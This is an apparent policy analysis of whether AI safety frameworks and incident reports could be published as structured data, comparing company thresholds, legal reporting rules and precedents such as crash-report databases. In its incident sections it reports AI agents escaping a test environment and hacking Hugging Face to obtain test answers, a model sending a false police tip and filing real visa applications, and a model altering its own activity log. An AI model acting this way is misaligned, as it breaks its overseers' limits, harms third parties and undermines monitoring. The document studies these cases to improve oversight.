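Companies also use the same word for different levels of danger. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help in creating known threats to novices, and OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Microsoft's "High" covers meaningful help to an expert with a novel threat, or to someone who has, for example, a STEM education with a known threat. Microsoft rates a model "Critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers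 for low-skilled people. Depending on where OpenAI's novice falls on Microsoft's scale, the same model could be "High" at OpenAI and "Critical" at Microsoft. A controlled vocabulary with the values "high" and "critical" would hide this difference unless each value came with the company's own definition.

The baselines differ too. OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, whereas Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as flexible, while xAI and Magic rely much more on benchmark scores.

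Some developers also spread their commitments across more than one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under California's law and overlaps with its older Preparedness Framework. Anthropic addresses the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents and calls its best-known policy voluntary. A data file would therefore have to record which document each commitment comes from and whether a regulator can enforce it.

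### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, measured the frameworks against practices from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their 65 weighted criteria fall into four groups. They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 companies for each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Peer ceiling |
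|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their actions, so a company with good unwritten practices would score badly. Low scores are also to be expected because the criteria come from industries with decades of experience.

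The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A structured file would make these gaps easy to see, because a company without a risk officer would leave the required risk_officer field blank.

Structured data would do less about vague promises. Most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and all of them scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they will accept. If a company writes that it may consider a pause, the accurate entry in a field called halt_development is "may consider". A program can find that entry in every company's file, but nobody can predict from it what the company will do. A yes/no field would be worse, because a company could enter "yes" without having fully committed to a pause.

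### One threshold, field by field

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a threshold for AI that automates research and development. The current text is version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version first when it updated its policy page on December 2.

Anthropic will treat the threshold as met in either of two situations. In one, its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

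1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

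The official PDF would have trouble meeting even the weak reading of the Act's definition, which requires only correct text in the right order. The clause is in one column of a three-column table that runs across several pages. When ordinary software extracts the text, it inserts passages from the other two columns into the middle of a sentence about why Anthropic tests AI research first. It also attaches a footnote number to the end of the word "progress".

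Meeting the strong reading means giving each part of the clause its own field:

| Field | Entry | What happens to the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| risk_area | automated_research | Mostly survives, though the policy also mentions fields such as energy and robotics, which Anthropic doesn't yet test |
| replacement_scope | All research scientists and engineers | Needs a judgement about what "fully substitute" means |
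| max_cost_ratio | 5 | Survives |
| progress_multiple | 2 | The number survives, but its meaning is lost without a footnote |
| baseline | Progress without significant AI help | Needs a judgement, because nobody can observe that rate today |
| min_generations | 3 | Survives |
| basis | Observed or expected | Survives if the file records which one applies |
| cause | Automation, plausibly and substantially | Needs a judgement about both adverbs |
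| future_trend | Greater acceleration seems likely | Needs a forecast |
| evidence | Link to the latest risk report | Partly lost, because Anthropic redacts the public version |
| required_safeguard | Five company plans, plus recommendations for the industry | The difference in force is lost if they share a list |
| decision_maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Survives, although the clause itself only says "we" |
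| exceptions | Depend on what competitors do | Lost in any short entry |
| version_date | 2026-07-08 | Survives |

The entry for progress_multiple is easy to misread. Anthropic explains in a footnote that doubling the rate means fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. In its example, more computing power and better algorithms together multiply the effective scale of AI by 9 in an ordinary year, so two such years multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. A programmer who saw only a 2 in the file might double 9 and get 18. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity may not double the rate of progress.

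The safeguards pose a different problem because they mix Anthropic's own plans with its recommendations for the whole industry. In one column, Anthropic says what it plans to do once a model meets the threshold, including keeping logs of all critical AI-development work and using AI to search them for security threats. In the next, it recommends more demanding measures, such as security good enough to stop even well-resourced attackers, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A file that listed both columns under required_safeguard would present the recommendations as promises. An extra field with the values "commitment", "goal" and "recommendation" would prevent this, and it may be the most useful field in a schema for frameworks.

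The decision-maker entry also needs a condition. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision on risk reports. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. A schema could use a separate record for each case.

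Other thresholds would be much easier to convert. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document that developers can copy, defines a threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it by achieving a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Nearly all of that fits into fields for success rate (0.5), task length (eight hours) and comparison group (median human experts). People could still disagree about whether such a model is dangerous, but they would know what the company had measured.

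Parts of Anthropic's documents are already close to data. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals with their status and dates. One goal was to find ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program, who earn rewards for doing so. Anthropic set this goal on February 19, 2026, with a target date of January 1, 2027, and marked it as completed on October 6. Software could easily track these dates across dozens of goals. Deciding whether Anthropic met this goal still takes judgement, and the company gives its assessment in a report.

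### A threshold both met and not met

A simple status field for the automated-research threshold could mislead. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold but called the judgement uncertain. The next day, the company told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

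A field called threshold_met would contain "no" on Monday and "yes" on Tuesday. To interpret the change, a reader would need to know whether each entry referred to a model or to the company's general progress, and whether it was based on observation or expectation. A well-designed schema could require both pieces of information, but a designer who had read only the weapons thresholds, which mostly concern what a particular model can do, might not think to include either.

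Outsiders disagreed about the same threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures, according to Zinner. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it "plausible" that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they hadn't. After reading METR's public findings, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had probably crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and wrote in a personal capacity.

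So a field for the acceleration factor could have held "less than 2", "1.97" or "2 or more", and there was a serious case for each. The public can't use the evidence field to determine which is right, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A structured file could mark each redaction and include the company's reason for it, but the evidence would still be missing.

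Structured data would have helped people find the decision, though. Zinner found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. If the company had to keep a public status record for each threshold, with the date of every change, a program could alert regulators and journalists the same day, and they wouldn't need to read an investment prospectus.

### What a comparison of versions would have shown

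Stelling and colleagues complain that some companies have weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell weakening from sensible adaptation unless companies log their changes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, is a good test of whether structured data would solve this problem, because critics say it dropped a promise to pause.

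The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that later versions up to 2.2 kept this approach. Under the text in force in May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if its abilities were far enough below the existing thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. As fields, the main changes might look like this:

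| Field | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| pause_without_safeguards | Yes | Only in listed scenarios |
| depends_on_competitors | No | Yes |
| future_safeguards | Specific standards | A strong argument that risk is contained |
| status_of_industry_safeguards | Not applicable | Recommendation |

One scenario requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. Another requires strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. It says it made the change because, if one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development.

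Anyone comparing the two columns would see that the promise had become conditional, but only if the schema already had fields for pausing and for competitors. The competitor field is less obvious, although a careful designer might have included it in 2025, since Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measured risk relative to competitors. Without that field, a program would show that the pause entry had changed, but the reason would appear only in the framework's prose.

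In this case, people didn't need a data file to notice the change, because Anthropic described it in the policy's introduction and published a separate explanation. A program can show that a commitment became conditional, but not whether that was a reasonable response to competition or a retreat, which is what people disagree about.

Structured versions would probably be more useful for spotting small changes. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote listing the attackers that one of its security standards doesn't cover. The old version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. If the file had a field for excluded attackers, a program would flag the change immediately. It would also flag a change to the interval between rounds of testing, which Anthropic extended from three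 months to six in October 2024, after finishing one round three days late.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a harder case, because its definition changed while its name stayed the same. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean faster progress or more productive researchers, and Anthropic clarified it in April. In July it revised the threshold again, so that it is not met if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays level. Anthropic concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A file that recorded only the threshold's name and status would not have shown these changes. To show them, it would need a separate identifier and date for each definition.

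A field for the importance of each change would be only as objective as the people filling it in. Anthropic (2026) says on its updates web page that neither of the April changes significantly altered the policy's substance. In the changelog inside the policy, it says much the same but adds that the threshold revision "involves some substantive changes". It is therefore unclear whether the entry for substantive_change should be "yes" or "no".

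Developers can also show changes without fields. Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy with the edits marked, for every 2026 version except 3.0. Redlines work well for revised sentences but not for a complete rewrite, where nearly every line is new. A structured comparison works better for a rewrite if the company says which new commitment replaces which old one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on policy changes, so a reader who wants the full history already has three places to look.

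A more modest benefit of structured files is that they would make comparisons easier to keep up to date. METR's table of common elements used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced about two months later. METR would have to reread the new document to correct its table. With structured files, a program could update the simple entries within minutes and list the rest for a person to check.

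### Security plans and strategic plans

The closest precedent for turning plans into data is the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) format for security plans and assessments. FedRAMP, the program that reviews the security of cloud services federal agencies want to buy, uses OSCAL. A provider's security plan often runs to hundreds of pages.

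NIST had already numbered and defined security measures, called controls, before OSCAL began, an advantage that AI frameworks lack. Under FedRAMP's current rules, a service at the moderate level has to address 323 of these controls. In an OSCAL file, a provider gives the identifier of each control, chooses a status such as "implemented" or "planned", and explains in prose how the control works. A program can therefore list every control that a provider has only planned, or compare two providers control by control. Someone still has to read the explanations to judge whether the security is adequate.

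Adoption was still slow. NIST released version 1.0 of OSCAL in June 2021, and Amazon Web Services announced the first OSCAL security plan from a cloud provider a year later. In July 2024, OMB's memorandum M-24-15 gave agencies two years to make sure their tools could read and produce OSCAL files. In 2025, FedRAMP started a faster route to approval, for which it asks for machine-readable evidence but doesn't require OSCAL. In January 2026, it proposed requiring machine-readable packages on the older route too, which suggests that most providers hadn't switched on their own.

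FedRAMP's experience suggests that a good schema can take more than five years to become normal practice, even when the subject has settled definitions and the customer is powerful. This is partly because both sides need new tools. A cloud provider gains little from a structured plan if the agency's staff still open it as a document. A regulator could probably move faster with frontier developers, since there are far fewer of them than cloud providers, but it would first have to write the equivalent of the control list.

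The other precedent, the GPRA Modernization Act of 2010, is more discouraging. It requires federal agencies to publish their strategic and performance plans in searchable, machine-readable formats. A suitable format, StratML, already existed. This XML format for strategic plans became an American national standard in 2009, and its core became an international standard in 2015. StratML has labels for an organization's mission, vision, values, goals, objectives and stakeholders, and each goal can have its own identifier.

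But the law didn't name StratML or any other format, and agencies mostly kept publishing PDFs. Volunteers, not the agencies, converted most of the plans in StratML's public collection. In 2025, about 15 years after Congress passed the law, OMB was still telling agencies to use machine-readable formats.

This is uncomfortably similar to the Illinois clause, which also says "machine-readable" without specifying a format. StratML also shows that a light schema can do little to clarify vague text. An agency can label "promote excellence" as a goal, and a program will correctly collect it alongside other agencies' goals, but readers still won't learn what the agency will do. An AI developer could label a promise to apply safeguards "as appropriate" just as easily, and the promise would remain vague.

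### A common schema, or a template too early

A fairly strong argument for a common schema is that it would make safety frameworks easier to compare. Stelling and colleagues needed four people to score and review 12 documents, and someone would have to repeat much of that work after every revision. If each company had to state its thresholds, safeguards and decision-makers in the same places, outsiders could spend their time judging whether the answers were adequate. Companies might also learn from one another, because a shared layout would make competitors' promises easier to find. The gap between the median score and the peer ceiling suggests a typical company could triple its score by copying what competitors already promise.

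One argument against a schema is that nobody yet knows what a good framework looks like, so a schema would fix today's ideas in place. Anthropic's history partly supports this. Its older policy matched each level of capability with specific controls, and a schema written in 2025 might well have required a list of controls for every threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic had decided that such lists were "overly rigid" for future models and preferred to ask for a strong argument that the risks are contained. A required field for controls would have fitted the old policy but hindered the new one, which critics of the rewrite might consider a good thing.

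Templates also attract people who want to finish quickly. METR's example framework has placeholders for developers to complete, and it marks which passages come from the European Union's code of practice and which from California's law. METR says the document is not state of the art and doesn't reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could still copy the sample wording under every heading, and a regulator who checked only for blank fields would accept the result.

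In the Carnegie report on California's law, Singer and colleagues write that AI changes so fast that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. They include the level of detail in frameworks among the early design choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. The law leaves much of that choice to developers, partly to produce evidence for later rules.

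A schema that specifies which questions companies must answer, but not what the answers should be, would narrow the disagreement. A regulator could require every company to identify each threshold, quote its full definition, say whether the response is a commitment or a goal, name the decision-maker and give the date of the last change. These requirements don't prescribe where a threshold should be or which safeguard is best. A company that prefers arguments to lists of controls could put its argument in a labeled block of text. Companies will tend to write policies that fit the form, but that seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of being able to see what each company has promised.

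California may soon go further and prescribe some of the answers. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which consulted outside experts and the emergency services office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would need verified protocols for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.

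Most of these proposals would need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). A federal law like the FRONTIER Act could displace whatever California passes.

If the state did set baseline standards, they could give AI frameworks a common numbered list, as NIST's controls did for cloud security plans. Every developer could mark each standard as met, planned or not applicable, with an explanation. Software could then compare companies without anyone having to decide whether two differently worded promises mean the same thing.

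The state's terms might not match the companies' own. California describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met while people are still heavily involved, if progress has doubled and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. A company could therefore be past its own threshold and well short of the state's. Its file would need a separate entry for each threshold, with its own definition. If a regulator merged the two into one field, that field would again show a threshold as both met and not met.

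## Incident reports as structured data

Incident reports look easier to turn into data than safety frameworks. A framework describes what a company intends to do in situations that may never arise, while an incident has a date and involves a particular model. The frontier laws also list what a report must contain. But most of the difficulty is in deciding whether an event counts as an incident and finding out what happened.

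### Four items or nine

California's incident provision, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a reporting mechanism with four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

As in the Example Labs record, the date and internal use fit into fields, and the statement is free text. The reasons need both a field and free text, because a developer may need a paragraph to explain why an event fits one of the four legal categories.

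New York and Illinois copied the list, though Illinois did so imperfectly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires the state's reporting form to include all four items, but a separate sentence on what developers must disclose omits internal use. A developer that left the internal-use item blank could argue that it had complied.

The list in the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act is shorter, covering the date, the reason and whether the incident involved internal use. It has no equivalent of the short statement, only a general request for "information relating to such incident", but the Under Secretary could add items by regulation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* similarly lets the state's regulator consider requiring more information after an incident.

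The European Union asks for much more in incident reports. Developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code lists nine items to report, including the chain of events, the developer's response and a root cause analysis.

| Law or code | Deadline for the first report | Later reports |
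|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident | Optional amendment |
| New York | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | Optional amendment |
| Illinois | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | Optional amendment |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Same as Illinois | Amendment "as necessary" |
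| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the American measures also require developers to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. They don't specify what that notice must contain.

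All these deadlines run from when the developer learned something, but none of the lists includes that date. An official would know when the incident happened and when the report arrived, but not whether the report was late. A field for the date of discovery would solve this.

An Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police complained of a delay of about two months. The state forms have a single date, which in this case would be July. Separate dates for the incident, its detection and the notification would show that most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the problem.

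Even the number of incidents can be unclear. Another Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August, when it was supposed to use a practice form. That could count as one incident lasting several months or as 20 incidents. The EU code handles this better than the state laws do, because its reports include start and end dates and developers can combine similar incidents in one report.

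The European Commission has also turned its nine items into a form. *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (Digital Policy Alert, 2025) describes a template with fields for developers to fill out, but MLex (2025) lists the template's formats as PDF and Word. The labeled fields help a human reader, but a program may still have to work out where each answer begins and ends. This may not matter much yet, because the code was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it, and an official can retype a handful of reports.

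### The Hugging Face breach on a state form

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, in an isolated environment without internet access. It had also turned off the safety filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents escaped from the environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes this as the first known autonomous cyber incident caused by systems not yet available to the public.

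From the public accounts, the four state items might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| incident_date | On or before July 16, 2026 |
| qualifying_reason | deception_of_developer, or none |
| internal_use | Probably yes |
| description | During a test of hacking ability, our models left an isolated environment and broke into another company's systems to get the test answers. |

The entry for internal use is uncertain because the laws don't define the term, and OpenAI was evaluating the models, not using them for its own work. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI, lists training, evaluation and internal use as three separate settings. A form could avoid the problem by offering those settings as values instead of asking a yes/no question.

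Three of the four kinds of incident in the state laws require actual harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth is deception, which requires the model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets some of these conditions. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and it wasn't publicly known whether they had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, not an attack on a real company. The catastrophic risk condition looks hardest to meet, since the financial harm was limited and the event was far from causing mass casualties.

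GovAI notes that California officials said the breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold. OpenAI didn't have to file anything, so no reporting format would have captured the breach in California. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the state counts only incidents above the threshold, its 2026 figures could omit this breach, the year's best-known AI incident.

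The FRONTIER Act would probably cover the breach, because under the bill a loss of control counts even if nobody is injured. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer might argue that it never lost control of a model it could still shut down.

Even if OpenAI had filed the four items, an official would have learned little. Arnold and Llerena collect questions that the public accounts left open in July, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and to warn Hugging Face, and whether anything similar had happened before. The questions about time would work well as fields. If a report had separate entries for when the breach began, when OpenAI noticed it, when it stopped and when the victim heard about it, a program could calculate every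 delay. Explaining how hard the environment was to escape would take several pages, and probably an expert to read them.

### The same breach on longer forms

The EU list captures far more of the case:

| EU item | Entry from the July accounts | Best form |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Start by July 16; the code accepts approximations | Fields |
| Harm and victim | Intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, with no physical injury | A field for the victim, prose for the harm |
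| Chain of events | Test, escape, internet access, intrusion | A list of dated steps |
| Model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | A field that accepts several values |
| Developer's response | OpenAI summarized the event publicly | Prose |
| Root cause | Partly known: OpenAI had turned off filters, and the isolated environment failed | Prose |
| Related patterns, including near misses | An open question | Counts and prose |

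The remaining two items are evidence of the model's role and any advice the developer has for the authorities. Together, the nine items would answer several of the questions above, because the root-cause analysis must cover the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. Someone comparing this breach with another would also learn that the models had fewer protections than the versions OpenAI sells. The list still has no item for the time of detection.

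A developer could structure the chain of events by recording each step with a time, the system involved and the safeguard that should have stopped it. Investigators could then search for every case in which a model got past the same type of safeguard. The developer would still need prose to explain why a safeguard failed, and it may not know why in the first few days.

In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a more general schema in *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Some call for a description, while others, such as severity, type of harm, people affected and industry, call for a choice from a list. Under this schema, the breach would be classified as an incident that harmed a business in the technology sector, and a researcher could find it alongside other attacks on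 companies.

The OECD wrote its criteria for all kinds of AI incidents, from biased hiring tools to car crashes. Details specific to this case, such as how OpenAI isolated the test, would mostly end up in the free-text description. The criteria suit people who want to count harms across the economy better than engineers who want to prevent the next escape. They may still become the common core of incident reporting. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, which doesn't cover general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) wrote that EU incident monitoring "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible".

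### Do people classify incidents the same way?

Public databases already record many AI incidents as structured data. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI launched in 2020 and the Responsible AI Collaborative now runs. Its editors group press reports about the same event under one incident number, and outside researchers add their own classifications. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find and sort news stories.

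Both databases rely largely on public information, so an incident that nobody makes public will not appear in either. The official state reports are confidential, and incidents below the legal threshold needn't appear in them. GovAI points out that the public learned of this year's incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators.

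The editors of the AI Incident Database have also found classification difficult. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, reviews more than 750 incidents and two sets of categories that researchers had applied to them. It concludes that uncertainty about causes, severity, the extent of harm and the technology involved is unavoidable, and that some patterns of events don't divide neatly into separate incidents. The 20 visa applications are an example. Some of this uncertainty comes from relying on news stories. A developer with its own logs should do better on the technical details, but it would have less of an advantage on severity because severity is a judgement.

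Official definitions also classify the same event differently, so they don't solve the problem. In October 2026, NIST issued voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, on handling incidents while developers train and evaluate AI agents. According to Hoefer, a "control incident" under this guidance is a significant action that nobody told the agent to take and that undermines its operator's limits or oversight, even if it affects nobody outside the company.

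| Definition | Probable classification of the Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| State laws | Not reportable, according to California officials |
| FRONTIER Act | Loss of control |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach |
| October 2026 federal guidance | Control incident, and also a cybersecurity incident |

The double classification in the last row is correct. Under the guidance, the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident. A schema that allowed only one value would omit one of these classifications. If both companies filed reports, officials would also need a shared identifier to avoid counting one event twice.

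The agencies also distinguish between an agent that breaks out by itself and one that an attacker has manipulated. Actions directed by an adversary don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. The two cases need different remedies, but a developer may not know within 72 hours which it is dealing with.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

The closest American precedent is a June 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. The Standing General Order covers both driverless systems, like Waymo's, and driver-assistance systems that need an attentive driver, like Tesla's Autopilot.

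NHTSA chose triggers that a company can check without analyzing the crash or deciding whether the software was to blame. The system must have been in use at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. For the most urgent reports, the crash must also have had a visible result, such as a death, a trip to the hospital or an inflated airbag. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, a developer may have to judge whether its model was deceptive, and whether the deception increased the risk of a catastrophe, before it knows whether to report.

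Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to update the report after ten days. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended the first deadline to five days. Operators of driverless systems report many minor crashes monthly.

NHTSA publishes the reports as CSV files, together with a document that defines the columns. There are more than a hundred columns, including these:

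| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| The report | Company, version, date the company learned of the crash, how it learned |
| The vehicle | Make, model, year, mileage, version of the automated system |
| The setting | City, type of road, speed limit, lighting, weather |
| The crash | What the vehicle hit, its speed, its movement beforehand, airbags, worst injury |
| The account | A free-text narrative |

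This design solves several of the problems above. There are separate columns for the date the company learned of the crash and the source of the information, which might be the car's data connection, a customer's complaint or the news. Many columns are paired with another that marks the value as "unknown", so a blank isn't ambiguous. A version number distinguishes first reports from updates. NHTSA also links reports about the same crash, because a manufacturer and an operator may both have to file one.

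But companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three kinds of information as confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. Through 2025, Tesla routinely withheld its narratives, while Waymo's were public. For a Tesla crash, a researcher could learn that the car hit a fixed object at a certain speed on a dry road, but usually not why. AI developers would have similar reasons to withhold their narratives, and doing so would hide more of what happened, because a loss of control over an AI system has no equivalent of a speed or a point of impact.

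The published data are also easy to misuse. In the first release, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and Honda for 90. NHTSA warned against using such figures to rank companies by safety. The files don't include the miles each company's systems had driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them. Companies with better monitoring can also look less safe because they learn of more crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers often depend on customers to report crashes.

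Both problems would affect AI incident data. A count of control incidents means little without a measure of how much the agents ran, such as hours of operation or number of tasks, and developers with good monitoring would find more incidents than careless ones. A schema could ask for hours of operation and the method of detection. This information wouldn't make comparisons between developers fair, but it would help readers see why they are unfair.

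The road-safety agency could also build on the standardized crash forms that police forces had filled in for decades, so "rear-end collision" and "serious injury" already had fairly settled meanings. "Escaped its test environment" lacks a similarly settled meaning, and test environments differ between AI developers.

### First reports and investigations

Early incident reports can leave out important facts. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted the dragging. In 2024, the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report.

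The form has columns for how each party was moving before a crash, but what the car did afterwards goes in the narrative, so every column could have been accurate while the most important fact was missing. Video and a longer investigation established what had happened. This case is a fairly strong reason not to rely on fields alone for events that are rare and unlike one another. The fields still had some value, because the order had already put the crash on record and made Cruise answerable for its account.

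Speed and completeness conflict in AI incidents too. After 72 hours, a developer may know which model was involved and whether the danger is over, but it will probably still be guessing at why the model behaved as it did. If it has to choose a cause from a list then, the guess is recorded as data. Amended reports are optional in all three states, so a wrong first entry could stay in the record indefinitely.

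The EU code deals with this by having developers report in stages. They provide the first seven items at the start and may leave the root cause and related patterns for later. If they don't know something, they record that. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, says one would expect a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. That field seems essential, because without it a program could treat a first guess and a final finding as equally reliable.

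American companies already report some incidents as partly structured data. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that SEC rules require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Since December 2024, companies have had to label these disclosures in XBRL. The labels mostly mark blocks of text on the nature, scope, timing and impact of an incident, and one marks what the company hasn't yet determined. The SEC has again asked for labeled prose where the subject doesn't suit numbers, and an AI regulator could easily copy this approach.

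Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for AI. Where quick reporting would interfere with stopping the harm, a developer would send only a simple notice, then a fuller report after the event or when officials ask. They also want authorities to have investigative powers, since officials often won't know which details they need until something has gone wrong. Schema designers have the same problem. Before July, few would have thought to include a field for whether a model had broken into another company to cheat on a test.

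GovAI goes further and recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI's breach led to a limited, voluntary investigation, which produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, but EU rules also don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with competitors.

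Structured data may help most with investigations, which depend on what the developer has kept. Under the October guidance, developers should preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their agents did, then analyze the root cause and write an after-action report. A log of an agent's actions is already machine-readable because software produces it as a series of time-stamped entries. A report could cite the entries behind each claim so that an investigator with access to the log could check it. In the Example Labs incident, the model altered its own activity log, which is a good reason to store a copy where the model can't access it. GovAI also wants regulators to specify which data developers must preserve.

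### Near misses and the White House process

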